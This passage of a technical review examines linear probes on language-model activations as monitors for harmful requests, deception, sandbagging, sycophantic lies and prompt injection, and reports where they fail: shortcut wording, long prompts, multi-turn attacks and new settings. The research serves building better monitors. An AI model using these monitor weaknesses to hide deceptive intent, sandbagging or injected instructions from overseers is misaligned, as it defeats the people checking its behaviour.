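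The learning rate could also explain part of LoRA's lead. LoRA and full fine-tuning both used $3 \times 10^{-4}$, ten times the higher of the two rates Wortsman and colleagues compared when fully fine-tuning CLIP. A rate that suits LoRA can be too high for full fine-tuning, and the smaller backbones' drop to 0.221 and 0.110 looks like a training failure. The paper also chose each model's stopping point by its average score on the test sets, which a user could not do.

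*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows how much the choice of learning rate can matter, though it measures average accuracy without any shift. It compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on a text model trained to classify unsafe prompts, with 15 runs per method. Full fine-tuning was about two points ahead at first. After each method got its own learning rate, chosen on validation data, LoRA reached 84.5 percent and full fine-tuning 84.1, a difference too small to favor either.

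## Do probes on language models fail in the same way?

Probes on language models mostly fail in the same way. They are often nearly perfect on data like their training data, but fail when harmless text shares the wording or format that was associated with the label in training. Changing the mix of training examples fixes much of this, as it does with images. Long texts add another problem, because the probe has to combine information from many tokens (words or parts of words) into one score.

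### How a probe reads a language model

At every layer, a language model computes a vector for each token. These vectors, called *activations* or hidden states, take the place of the image embedding. To build a probe, one chooses a layer, combines the activations of the tokens (*pooling*), and fits a linear classifier, usually logistic regression, to labeled texts. For a text with activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a probe that averages over tokens computes the probability

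$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability and training sets $w$ and $b$. Other probes read only the last token, whose activation can reflect the whole text because the model computes it from all the tokens before it. The label can be any property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful or a reply is deceptive.

The model already computes these activations when it answers, so a company can afford to run a probe on every query. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as checking each query with a language model.

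Spurious features enter through the training texts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found one in a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period and the human ones in a space, and the probes read the last token. A single feature that responded mainly to punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82. (On AUROC, the ranking measure from the chest X-ray studies, guessing scores 0.5.)

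### Harmful wording without harmful intent

Datasets of harmful requests have a similar flaw, because their harmless half usually comes from a different source with different phrasing. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei et al., 2025) trained linear probes on the last token's activation in seven models. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from one of two other collections. The probes were at least 98.8 percent accurate on held-out examples from the same sources, but they detected between 0 and 43 percent of the harmful requests in two new collections, HarmBench and AdvBench.

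Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Depending on the model and datasets, probes still classified 63 to 92 percent of these harmless sentences as harmful. They also flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Simple word-count classifiers did nearly as well as the probes on the original data.

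When GPT-4o also rephrased the cleaned sentences, the probes classified 83 to 100 percent of them correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes rely on instructional phrasing. But the same kind of probe had also classified most unfamiliar harmful requests as harmless, so accuracy may have recovered only because the rephrased sentences no longer resembled the harmful training examples.

When asked directly, three of the models classified at least 96.5 percent of the requests in each dataset correctly. But the question may have changed what the models computed, so the activations that the probes read may not have contained the same information. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) uses this effect to make probes transfer better between datasets. Adding an instruction to classify the input improved transfer even when the instruction named only the meaningless labels A and B.

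A stricter test uses pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analyzing it during an authorized investigation. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) ran this test on probes for five language models, trained on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on broad test data to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs. At thresholds meant to catch 95 percent of harmful requests, the probes caught 94 to 100 percent but also flagged 69 to 99 percent of the harmless ones.

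Changing the threshold alone did not solve this. When Schwarz chose a new threshold on some of the pairs and tested it on the rest, the two error rates still averaged 23 to 33 percent. Training on the matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models tested, so the activations did contain it. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that shallow patterns are inherent to probing is therefore too strong.

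The problem also appears without matched pairs. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

### Deception probes in new settings

Deception has no standard wording, so researchers often use instructions to create contrasting training examples. They give the model the same factual statement twice, once after telling it to pretend to be honest and once after telling it to pretend to be deceptive, and train the probe to tell the two apart. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested such a probe on ten datasets of honest and deceptive replies from Google's Gemma 2 9B. Its AUROC averaged 0.689, but it was 0.374, worse than guessing, on one dataset where models face pressure to lie about facts they know.

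They then trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The instruction pair explained 70.6 percent of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7 percent, and the choice of tokens 0.6 percent, although they tried only three layers. The best single pair, chosen on validation data, raised the average AUROC to 0.721. Choosing the best of 23 pairs separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that choice used the test results, so 0.797 overstates what a user could achieve.

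Probes trained on the test datasets themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. This suggests that the activations contain the needed information, but such a probe can also learn shortcuts in its own dataset.

Yoo and Skapars (2026) provide better evidence in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on reports about insider trading and on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. AUROC was 0.706 for insider trading and 0.606 for sandbagging. They then expressed the activations in their 100 directions of greatest variance and searched for the few directions on which a role-playing probe transferred best. With about 15 directions, AUROC rose to 0.929 and 0.832. They used examples from the new setting to help choose the directions, but fitted the probe's weights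 only on role-playing examples. The original probe had therefore combined directions that transfer with others that do not.

Truth probes show the same mixture. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on each of five types of statement, including definitions, logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds. With Llama 3.3 70B, each probe worked well on the other four types but scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all types of truth and lying together scored high on every type.

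The probes also failed on a dataset where the user asks for dishonest statements and a true reply counts as a lie. This is partly because of how the dataset defines a lie, since a probe that detects literal truth has to fail there.

To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compare the weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ of probes trained on two datasets, using the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

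$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This measure explained 98 percent of the variance in transfer, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56 percent. The measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the result mainly shows that a probe transfers when it agrees with one trained on the target. The measure also can't predict transfer to a setting without labeled data.

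### Do interpretable features transfer better?

If each of a probe's inputs had a clear meaning, a person or a language model could remove the spurious ones. *Sparse autoencoders* are networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Many of these features respond to something describable, such as mentions of living rooms.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on sparse-autoencoder features with ordinary methods on 113 classification tasks, mostly with Gemma 2 9B. They limited the training data to between 2 and 1,024 examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent, and flipped up to half of the labels. On eight tasks they also changed the test data, for example by translating it. The sparse-autoencoder probes did worse than plain logistic regression on average in all four conditions. With enough balanced data, they won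 on only 2.2 percent of tasks.

Spurious features explained little of the failure under shift. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight features by relevance and dropped the least relevant. This improved AUROC on translated or altered data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, much less than the shift had reduced it. In the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the best feature was relevant but too narrow. It did not respond to the French phrase, so its AUROC was 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French.

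Yoo and Skapars had more success with a similar idea. A language model described their 100 directions and rated how well each should generalize, without seeing the new settings. A probe on the 19 highest-rated directions raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on insider trading reports, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. Both results come from one model and one training dataset.

### From short prompts to long ones

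Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations, but users can give Gemini up to about a million tokens. Their long test prompts combined a request with whole code repositories.

Averaging fails on long prompts because the other tokens outweigh the few that score high. Suppose each of 20 tokens in a harmful request scores 6 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 0.4, so a threshold of zero catches the request. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, so the same threshold misses it. Using the highest score instead would catch the request in both prompts, but a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would then have 900,000 chances to cause a false alarm.

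The measured errors, in percent, follow this pattern.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention (learned weights for tokens) | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Sum of several maximum scores | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Highest average over 10-token windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

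The window probe, which also uses a small nonlinear network and learned token weights, did almost as well on long prompts as the attention probe trained on them. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A different pooling method can therefore replace expensive training data when only prompt length changes.

It doesn't help the probe tell attacks from legitimate security work. The window probe still flagged 6.7 percent of short harmless questions about security and missed 26 percent of attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data included similar examples. Kramár and colleagues conclude that good results across all their tests require both a suitable architecture and diverse training data. They also recommend passing uncertain cases to a language model. Passing on 8 percent of queries gave a lower error than using the probe or the language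 model alone, though the error bars are wide.

### Matched and more varied training data

If the training set creates the shortcut, adding examples that contradict the shortcut should remove it. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested this on probes meant to detect whether a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use. The tests in the training data were benchmark questions and the ordinary prompts were chats, so format predicted the label perfectly, as background would in a Waterbirds training set with no birds on mismatched backgrounds. When a language model rewrote chats as benchmark questions, the probe classified 94.5 percent of them as tests. After training on both kinds of prompt in both formats, it made this mistake on 7.2 percent.

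Devbunova tested the new probe on held-out prompts from the same four sources. All the conversational "tests" came from a single dialogue dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognize the sources instead of a general difference between tests and ordinary use.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports a more thorough experiment with six models. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read. Probes are usually trained to distinguish moments just after the agent has read an injection from other moments in the same runs. A classifier given only seven numbers about position and text length, and nothing from the model, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on this task.

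They added two main kinds of harmless example. A *clean twin* is the same moment in a run without the injection, and a *look-alike* is a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. The table shows the median percentage of these examples that a probe wrongly flagged in applications it had seen in training.

| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57 | 96 |
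| With clean twins | 22 | 89 |
| With look-alikes | 37 | 12 |
| With both | 16 | 9 |

Look-alikes were needed to remove the formatting shortcut, while clean twins were more effective against the position shortcut. A probe trained on the full training set, which also included injections without special formatting, distinguished attacks from their clean twins with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.87 for a standard probe.

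In new applications, the false alarm rate on clean twins fell from 70 to 6 percent, but AUROC rose only from 0.90 to 0.92. Most of the drop in false alarms therefore came from lower scores overall, not from better discrimination. At the default threshold, the new probe also caught only 58 percent of attacks that had no special formatting, down from 95 percent.

How varied a probe's training data must be depends on the property it detects. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on conversations written by language models. A typical probe made half of its eventual improvement after 22 examples for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for replies that follow the user's instructions.

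When the examples matched one kind of test conversation, 7 to 11 were enough for all three properties. The difference between properties came from how well probes transferred to other kinds of conversation. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation had an AUROC of 0.98 on the others, compared with 0.80 for following instructions. Adding new kinds of conversation is therefore nearly redundant for detecting high stakes but necessary for following instructions. A developer can measure this transfer on generated data before deciding what else to generate.

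Balancing the classes is different from balancing the groups, and it can hurt when positive examples are very rare. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested spam and honesty detection with 1 to 10 positive examples. Training on many negative examples worked better on average than discarding negatives to match the number of positives. A later version, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), cautions that spam is a simple concept for current models and that the result may not carry over to complex misbehavior.

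### What does an accurate probe show about the model?

Researchers also use probes to argue that a model represents a property, such as truth, as a direction in its activations. High probe accuracy is weak evidence for this. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) points out that a linear probe can also decode almost any smooth property of the input from a wide enough network with random weights. In the paper's simulation, about 100 outputs from a random network were enough to recover a point's two coordinates almost perfectly.

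They propose reversing the prediction. If $z$ contains the properties and $f(x)$ is the embedding, one fits the best linear prediction $\hat f(z)$ of the embedding and computes

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - \hat f(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - \mathbb{E} f(x)\|^2}$$

which is the share of the embedding's variance that the properties explain. In the simulation with 1,024 outputs, this share was 0.99 for a network trained to report the coordinates with a penalty on large weights, and about 0.2 for a random one, although probes decoded both almost perfectly. Two further tests measure whether the properties explain the embedding's main directions of variance and whether a probe still works when the style of the input changes.

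Kutluozen and colleagues applied the tests to vision models, including DINOv3, using drawn scenes with known object positions. Linear probes on DINOv3 explained 88 percent of the variance in the positions. The positions explained only 18 percent of the variance in the embeddings, compared with 2 percent for an untrained copy of the network. Pretraining had clearly added structure, but most of the variance in the embeddings had no linear relation to the positions. When the drawing style changed, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. Kutluozen and colleagues leave language models to future work.

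A property can thus be easy to decode and still account for little of the variance in the activations. A probe for such a property is vulnerable to shortcuts, because ordinary training favors high-variance directions. The probe can still work as a monitor, as long as it is accurate on the texts it is used on.

A probe may also find a direction that the model doesn't use. Ying and colleagues changed activations along the directions their probes found. Changes along directions specific to one type of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while changes along the general direction, which classified all types well, made its performance slightly worse.

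## How far can the reported gains be trusted?

The largest gains are too big to be measurement error. On CelebA, for example, contrastive adapting reached 90.0 percent worst-group accuracy, compared with 11.9 percent for an ordinary probe on the same embeddings. But many claims that one repair beats another rest on differences of a few points, which can come from the choice of settings, a small test group or a better backbone.

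### Choosing settings without group labels

Most methods that avoid group labels in training still use them in the validation data, as Kirichenko and colleagues point out. *Just Train Twice* (2021) states this explicitly. Its method, JTT, trains a network briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, tested what happens without those labels. They fine-tuned whole ResNet-18 networks with JTT and two similar methods, LfF and MaskTune, and chose the settings by average validation accuracy. For each method they report the *price of unawareness*, which is the highest worst-group accuracy among all settings tried, divided by the chosen setting's worst-group accuracy. Multiplying this ratio by the chosen setting's worst-group accuracy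 gives the approximate figures for the best settings below, in percent.

| Method | Waterbirds, best setting | Waterbirds, chosen setting | CelebA, best setting | CelebA, chosen setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.2 | 44.9 | 35.0 | 34.8 |
| JTT | 60.5 | 44.5 | 47.1 | 37.8 |
| LfF | 67.5 | 51.1 | 67.2 | 40.0 |
| MaskTune | 54.5 | 35.7 | 39.7 | 37.0 |

On Waterbirds, JTT's 14-point lead over ERM disappears. LfF's lead falls from 21 points to 6 on Waterbirds and from 32 to 5 on CelebA. The best settings were chosen using the test data, so their results somewhat overstate what tuning on labeled validation data would achieve.

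A search that selects settings by average validation accuracy tends to reject the robust ones. Suppose a setting raises accuracy by 30 points on a minority that makes up 5 percent of the validation data, and lowers it by 2 points on the rest. The average changes by 0.05 × 30 − 0.95 × 2 = −0.4 points, so the search discards it. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports the same problem on CelebA, where many methods that infer groups did worse than ERM when average accuracy determined the stopping point.

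A head's accuracy is also sensitive to its settings. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) fits a logistic regression to examples with very high and very low losses. Worst-group validation accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 10 points on Waterbirds, 16 on CelebA and 25 on UrbanCars.

A better selection rule recovers much of the loss. Yang and colleagues used six datasets to compare rules for deciding when to stop training. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below that of the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the highest worst-*class* accuracy, which needs no group labels, lost only 1.8 points. On CelebA the losses were 18.6 and 5.0 points. The worst-class rule probably works because the worst group often belongs to the rarer class, as blond men do, so it may help less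 where the classes are equally common.

Another option is to infer the groups in the validation data. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) clusters the training images, assigns the validation images to the same clusters, and selects the model with the best accuracy on its worst cluster. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead use a method that adds no settings to tune. It splits each class in two according to how each example's loss changed during training, repeats examples from the smaller part until the two are the same size, and retrains. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.9 percent on Waterbirds, well above ERM, but only 40.0 percent on CelebA, where group DRO with true group labels reached 85.7 percent.

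### Adapters tuned separately for each task

CLIP adapters for small training sets have a similar problem, even when average accuracy is the goal. Gao and colleagues searched over the blending weight $\alpha$ on each dataset and reported the best result. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues, 2023) took the best settings for one dataset and used them on another. Accuracy fell by as much as 21 percent relative to a linear probe that starts from the zero-shot class embeddings.

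They then gave each method one fixed configuration for all tasks. The first two columns of results below are average accuracies over 11 datasets with a CLIP ResNet-50. The last two are for a ViT-B/16 trained on 16 images per ImageNet class.

| Method | 1 image per class | 16 images per class | ImageNet | Average of four shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 57.7 | 57.7 | 68.7 | 57.2 |
| Linear probe, random start | 30.4 | 67.5 | 63.0 | 40.4 |
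| Linear probe, zero-shot start | 61.3 | 74.4 | 69.7 | 53.7 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 58.4 | 73.4 | 68.5 | 50.7 |
| TIP-Adapter, fine-tuned | 60.3 | 71.4 | 51.7 | 35.6 |
| CLAP | 62.8 | 74.6 | 73.4 | 60.0 |

With one image per class, a probe that starts from zero-shot weights is 31 points more accurate than one that starts from random weights. The first probe also uses CLIP's temperature, keeps class weights at length 1 and trains on augmented images. A new adapter can therefore look better than it is when compared with a weak probe.

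CLAP, their own method, adds a penalty to this probe for moving away from the zero-shot weights:

$$\sum_{c} \lambda_c\, \|w_c - \hat v_c\|^2$$

Here $w_c$ is the trained weight vector for class $c$ and $\hat v_c$ is its text embedding. The penalty strength $\lambda_c$ is the average probability that zero-shot classification gives to class $c$ on its training images. The weights for classes that CLIP already recognizes well therefore stay closer to their text embeddings, and the penalty needs no tuning. With ViT-B/16, CLAP was the only trained method that beat zero-shot classification under dataset shift.

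Later work confirms that tuning is a problem and suggests that it isn't the only one. In *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that blend each class's text embedding with the mean embedding of its training images. They tested 4,800 combinations of dataset, backbone, number of images, random seed and prompt type. Even when they chose the blending ratio on the test set, CLAP was 1.9 points more accurate without using any validation data (confidence interval 0.9 to 3.0). They built the blended classifiers themselves, so the result applies to that family of methods, not to any one published system.

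Tuning on test data still happens. *LE-GDA* (2026) found that the reference code for an earlier method, GDA-CLIP, chooses its ImageNet blending weight on the same 50,000 images it uses for evaluation. When *Project and Mix* (2026) applied settings chosen on ImageNet to other datasets, the performance of existing training-free methods varied widely.

Cross-validation on the few training images isn't a reliable way to choose settings, according to *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026). With one satellite image per class, nine settings for a small DINOv2 model gave accuracies from 42.5 to 71.0 percent. An ensemble over learning rates and training lengths, which removes the need to choose one, reached 70.7 percent. *Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) and *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) instead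 fix the settings in advance.

### How large is the sampling error?

If a classifier's true accuracy on a group is $p$ and the test set has $n$ examples of that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so at 90 percent accuracy the standard error is $\sqrt{0.09/180} \approx 0.022$, or 2.2 percentage points, and a 95 percent interval runs from about 85.6 to 94.4 percent. The test counts in the table come from Hill and colleagues, except those for Living-17.

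| Dataset | Smallest test group | Standard error at 90% | Standard error at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | about 50 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| CelebA | 180 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Waterbirds | 642 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| MultiNLI | 886 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| CivilComments, four groups | 6,455 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Zhang and Ré don't state the group size for Living-17. Their zero-shot and prompted accuracies on its worst group (4, 6, 30 and 48 percent) are all multiples of two, which suggests 50 images per subclass. Yang and colleagues' test set has 1,700 images in 17 classes, presumably with two subclasses each, which would also give 50 images per subclass.

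Many published differences are smaller than these errors. Project-Probe-Aggregate's 1.1-point lead over contrastive adapting on CelebA is a difference of two photographs, and the balanced probe's four-point lead over contrastive adapting on Living-17 with ViT-L/14 is also a difference of about two.

Comparing two classifiers on the same images reduces the error, because both tend to get the same hard images wrong. Suppose classifier A gets 162 of the 180 blond men right and B gets 158. If A alone is right on 10 and B alone on 6, the difference is 2.2 points with a standard error of

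$$\frac{\sqrt{10 + 6 - (10-6)^2/180}}{180} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give 3.3 points. Even the paired comparison can't show that A is better. Papers rarely report how often the classifiers disagree, so a reader usually can't make this calculation.

Repeating the training doesn't remove the sampling error, because every run uses the same test images. On Living-17, Yang and colleagues report 31.1 percent for one method, with a variation of ± 0.1 over three runs. If the worst group there is a class of 100 images, the sampling error is about 4.6 points. The methods in that comparison range from 24.3 to 33.1 percent.

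Taking the minimum over many small groups also biases measured worst-group accuracy downward. Zhang and Ré's version of Living-17 appears to have 68 groups, four in each class. A classifier with a true accuracy of 90 percent on every group would have a measured worst-group accuracy of about 79 percent on average, because the minimum selects the group with the unluckiest sample. A benchmark with more groups or smaller ones therefore looks harder even when the classifier is equally accurate on all of them.

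### Faults in Waterbirds

Some landbirds in Waterbirds are mislabeled as waterbirds. When one of them appears on land, it counts towards the hardest group, waterbirds on land. The bird and the background both indicate "landbird", but that answer is scored as wrong. Worst-group accuracy can therefore make a classifier seem to rely on the background when it has recognized the bird correctly. A method can also score higher by learning the wrong labels.

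Half of the birds in the validation set are on the mismatched background, compared with 5 percent in the training set. Ordinary validation accuracy therefore contains information about the groups, even if nobody uses a group label. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each group by its share of the training data.

The difference in balance also affects comparisons of last-layer retraining methods, because some fit the head to validation data and others to training data. In Yang and colleagues' tests without group labels, deep feature reweighting reached 89.0 percent on Waterbirds, while classifier retraining (CRT), which balances the classes when it retrains the head, reached 76.3 percent. The gap was only about four points (73.7 and 69.6 percent) on CelebA, whose validation set is about as unbalanced as its training set. The better-balanced validation photographs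 may explain much of the gap on Waterbirds.

### Better backbones and better methods

Zhang and Ré compare their CLIP adapters with earlier methods that retrain a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. On CelebA, the adapter on CLIP's ResNet-50 scored 90.0 percent and the best earlier method scored 89.8 percent. They conclude that an adapter can match these methods while training about one percent as many weights. The comparison can't show whether contrastive adapting is a better training method, because the 0.2-point difference amounts to less than one photograph and the two backbones had very different pretraining data.

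Testing every method on every backbone helps separate their effects, though the split may still depend on which change is counted first. On Waterbirds, an ERM probe on CLIP's ResNet-50 scored 7.9 percent, and contrastive adapting on ViT-L/14 scored 86.9 percent. Changing the backbone first adds 58 of the 79 points, while changing the method first adds 76. A paper that reports only the two endpoints can therefore credit most of the gain to either change.

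Yang and colleagues found that larger pretraining datasets consistently improved worst-group accuracy. Pretraining data can also overlap with the test data. Li and colleagues cite evidence that CLIP's pretraining data leak class information into common few-shot benchmarks.

### Broad comparisons and unlisted attributes

A method that works on Waterbirds and CelebA may not work on other kinds of group shift. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets. They tried 16 random hyperparameter settings for each method, then ran the best one three times. Without any group labels, worst-group accuracy averaged 59.9 percent for ERM, 60.1 for JTT, 66.1 for CRT and 66.2 for deep feature reweighting.

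They also balanced the training data separately for the backbone and the classifier, balancing classes instead of groups, which were unknown. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM.

| Kind of shift | Balanced backbone | Balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Rare attribute | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Rare class | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute unseen in training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

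Retraining the classifier helps with the two kinds of shift that dominate the standard image benchmarks and does nothing for the others.

A gain in worst-group accuracy can also come with lower precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. CelebA's test set, for example, has 180 blond men and 7,535 men who are not blond. If a new head found 162 of the blond men, up from 90, but wrongly labeled 8 percent of the other men blond, up from 1 percent, precision among men would fall from about 55 to 21 percent. In medicine, a similar change would mean many more false alarms.

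More recent comparisons are careful but narrower. Hill and colleagues (2025) controlled the group proportions on four familiar datasets, each with one known attribute. The few-shot benchmarks of 2026 described above cover many tasks, but their main results are for average accuracy.

Real data can have several shortcuts, and the number of groups grows quickly with each one. Two classes and ten yes-or-no attributes make 2,048 groups, which would leave fewer than ten of CelebA's 19,962 test images per group on average. Small groups already appear to be a problem in NICO++, one of Yang and colleagues' datasets. It averages about 49 test images for each combination of its 60 classes and six contexts, but some methods had a worst-group accuracy of exactly 25.0 or 33.3 percent in all three runs, which suggests that the worst group contained only a handful of images.

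A method for removing shortcuts can also lower accuracy when there are none to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested JTT on CUB, an image dataset of 200 bird species with no known spurious correlation. Average accuracy was 69.9 percent with JTT, compared with 74.8 percent with ERM.

### A test protocol

The following protocol would catch most of these problems:

1. Compare all methods on the same frozen embeddings. Include zero-shot classification, a well-tuned ERM probe that starts from the zero-shot weights, a class-balanced probe and a probe trained on balanced groups. Repeat the whole comparison on a second backbone.
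2. Give the validation set the same group proportions as the training set, and use the test set for no choices at all. Report the size of every test group. On Waterbirds, give results with both the original and the corrected labels.
3. Try the same number of settings for each method. Report worst-group accuracy three times, with fixed default settings, with settings chosen by worst-class accuracy, and with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy.
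4. Train with at least five random seeds, drawing new balanced subsets each time, and report the variation between runs.
5. Resample the test images within each group, recompute both methods' worst-group accuracy on the same resampled images, and report a 95 percent interval for the difference. As a guide to group size, an interval of ±2 points around an accuracy of 90 percent takes about 860 images.
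6. Once every choice is final, measure accuracy across an attribute that played no part in training or tuning, such as glasses in CelebA. Also test on a dataset without a known shortcut, and report average accuracy and precision there.
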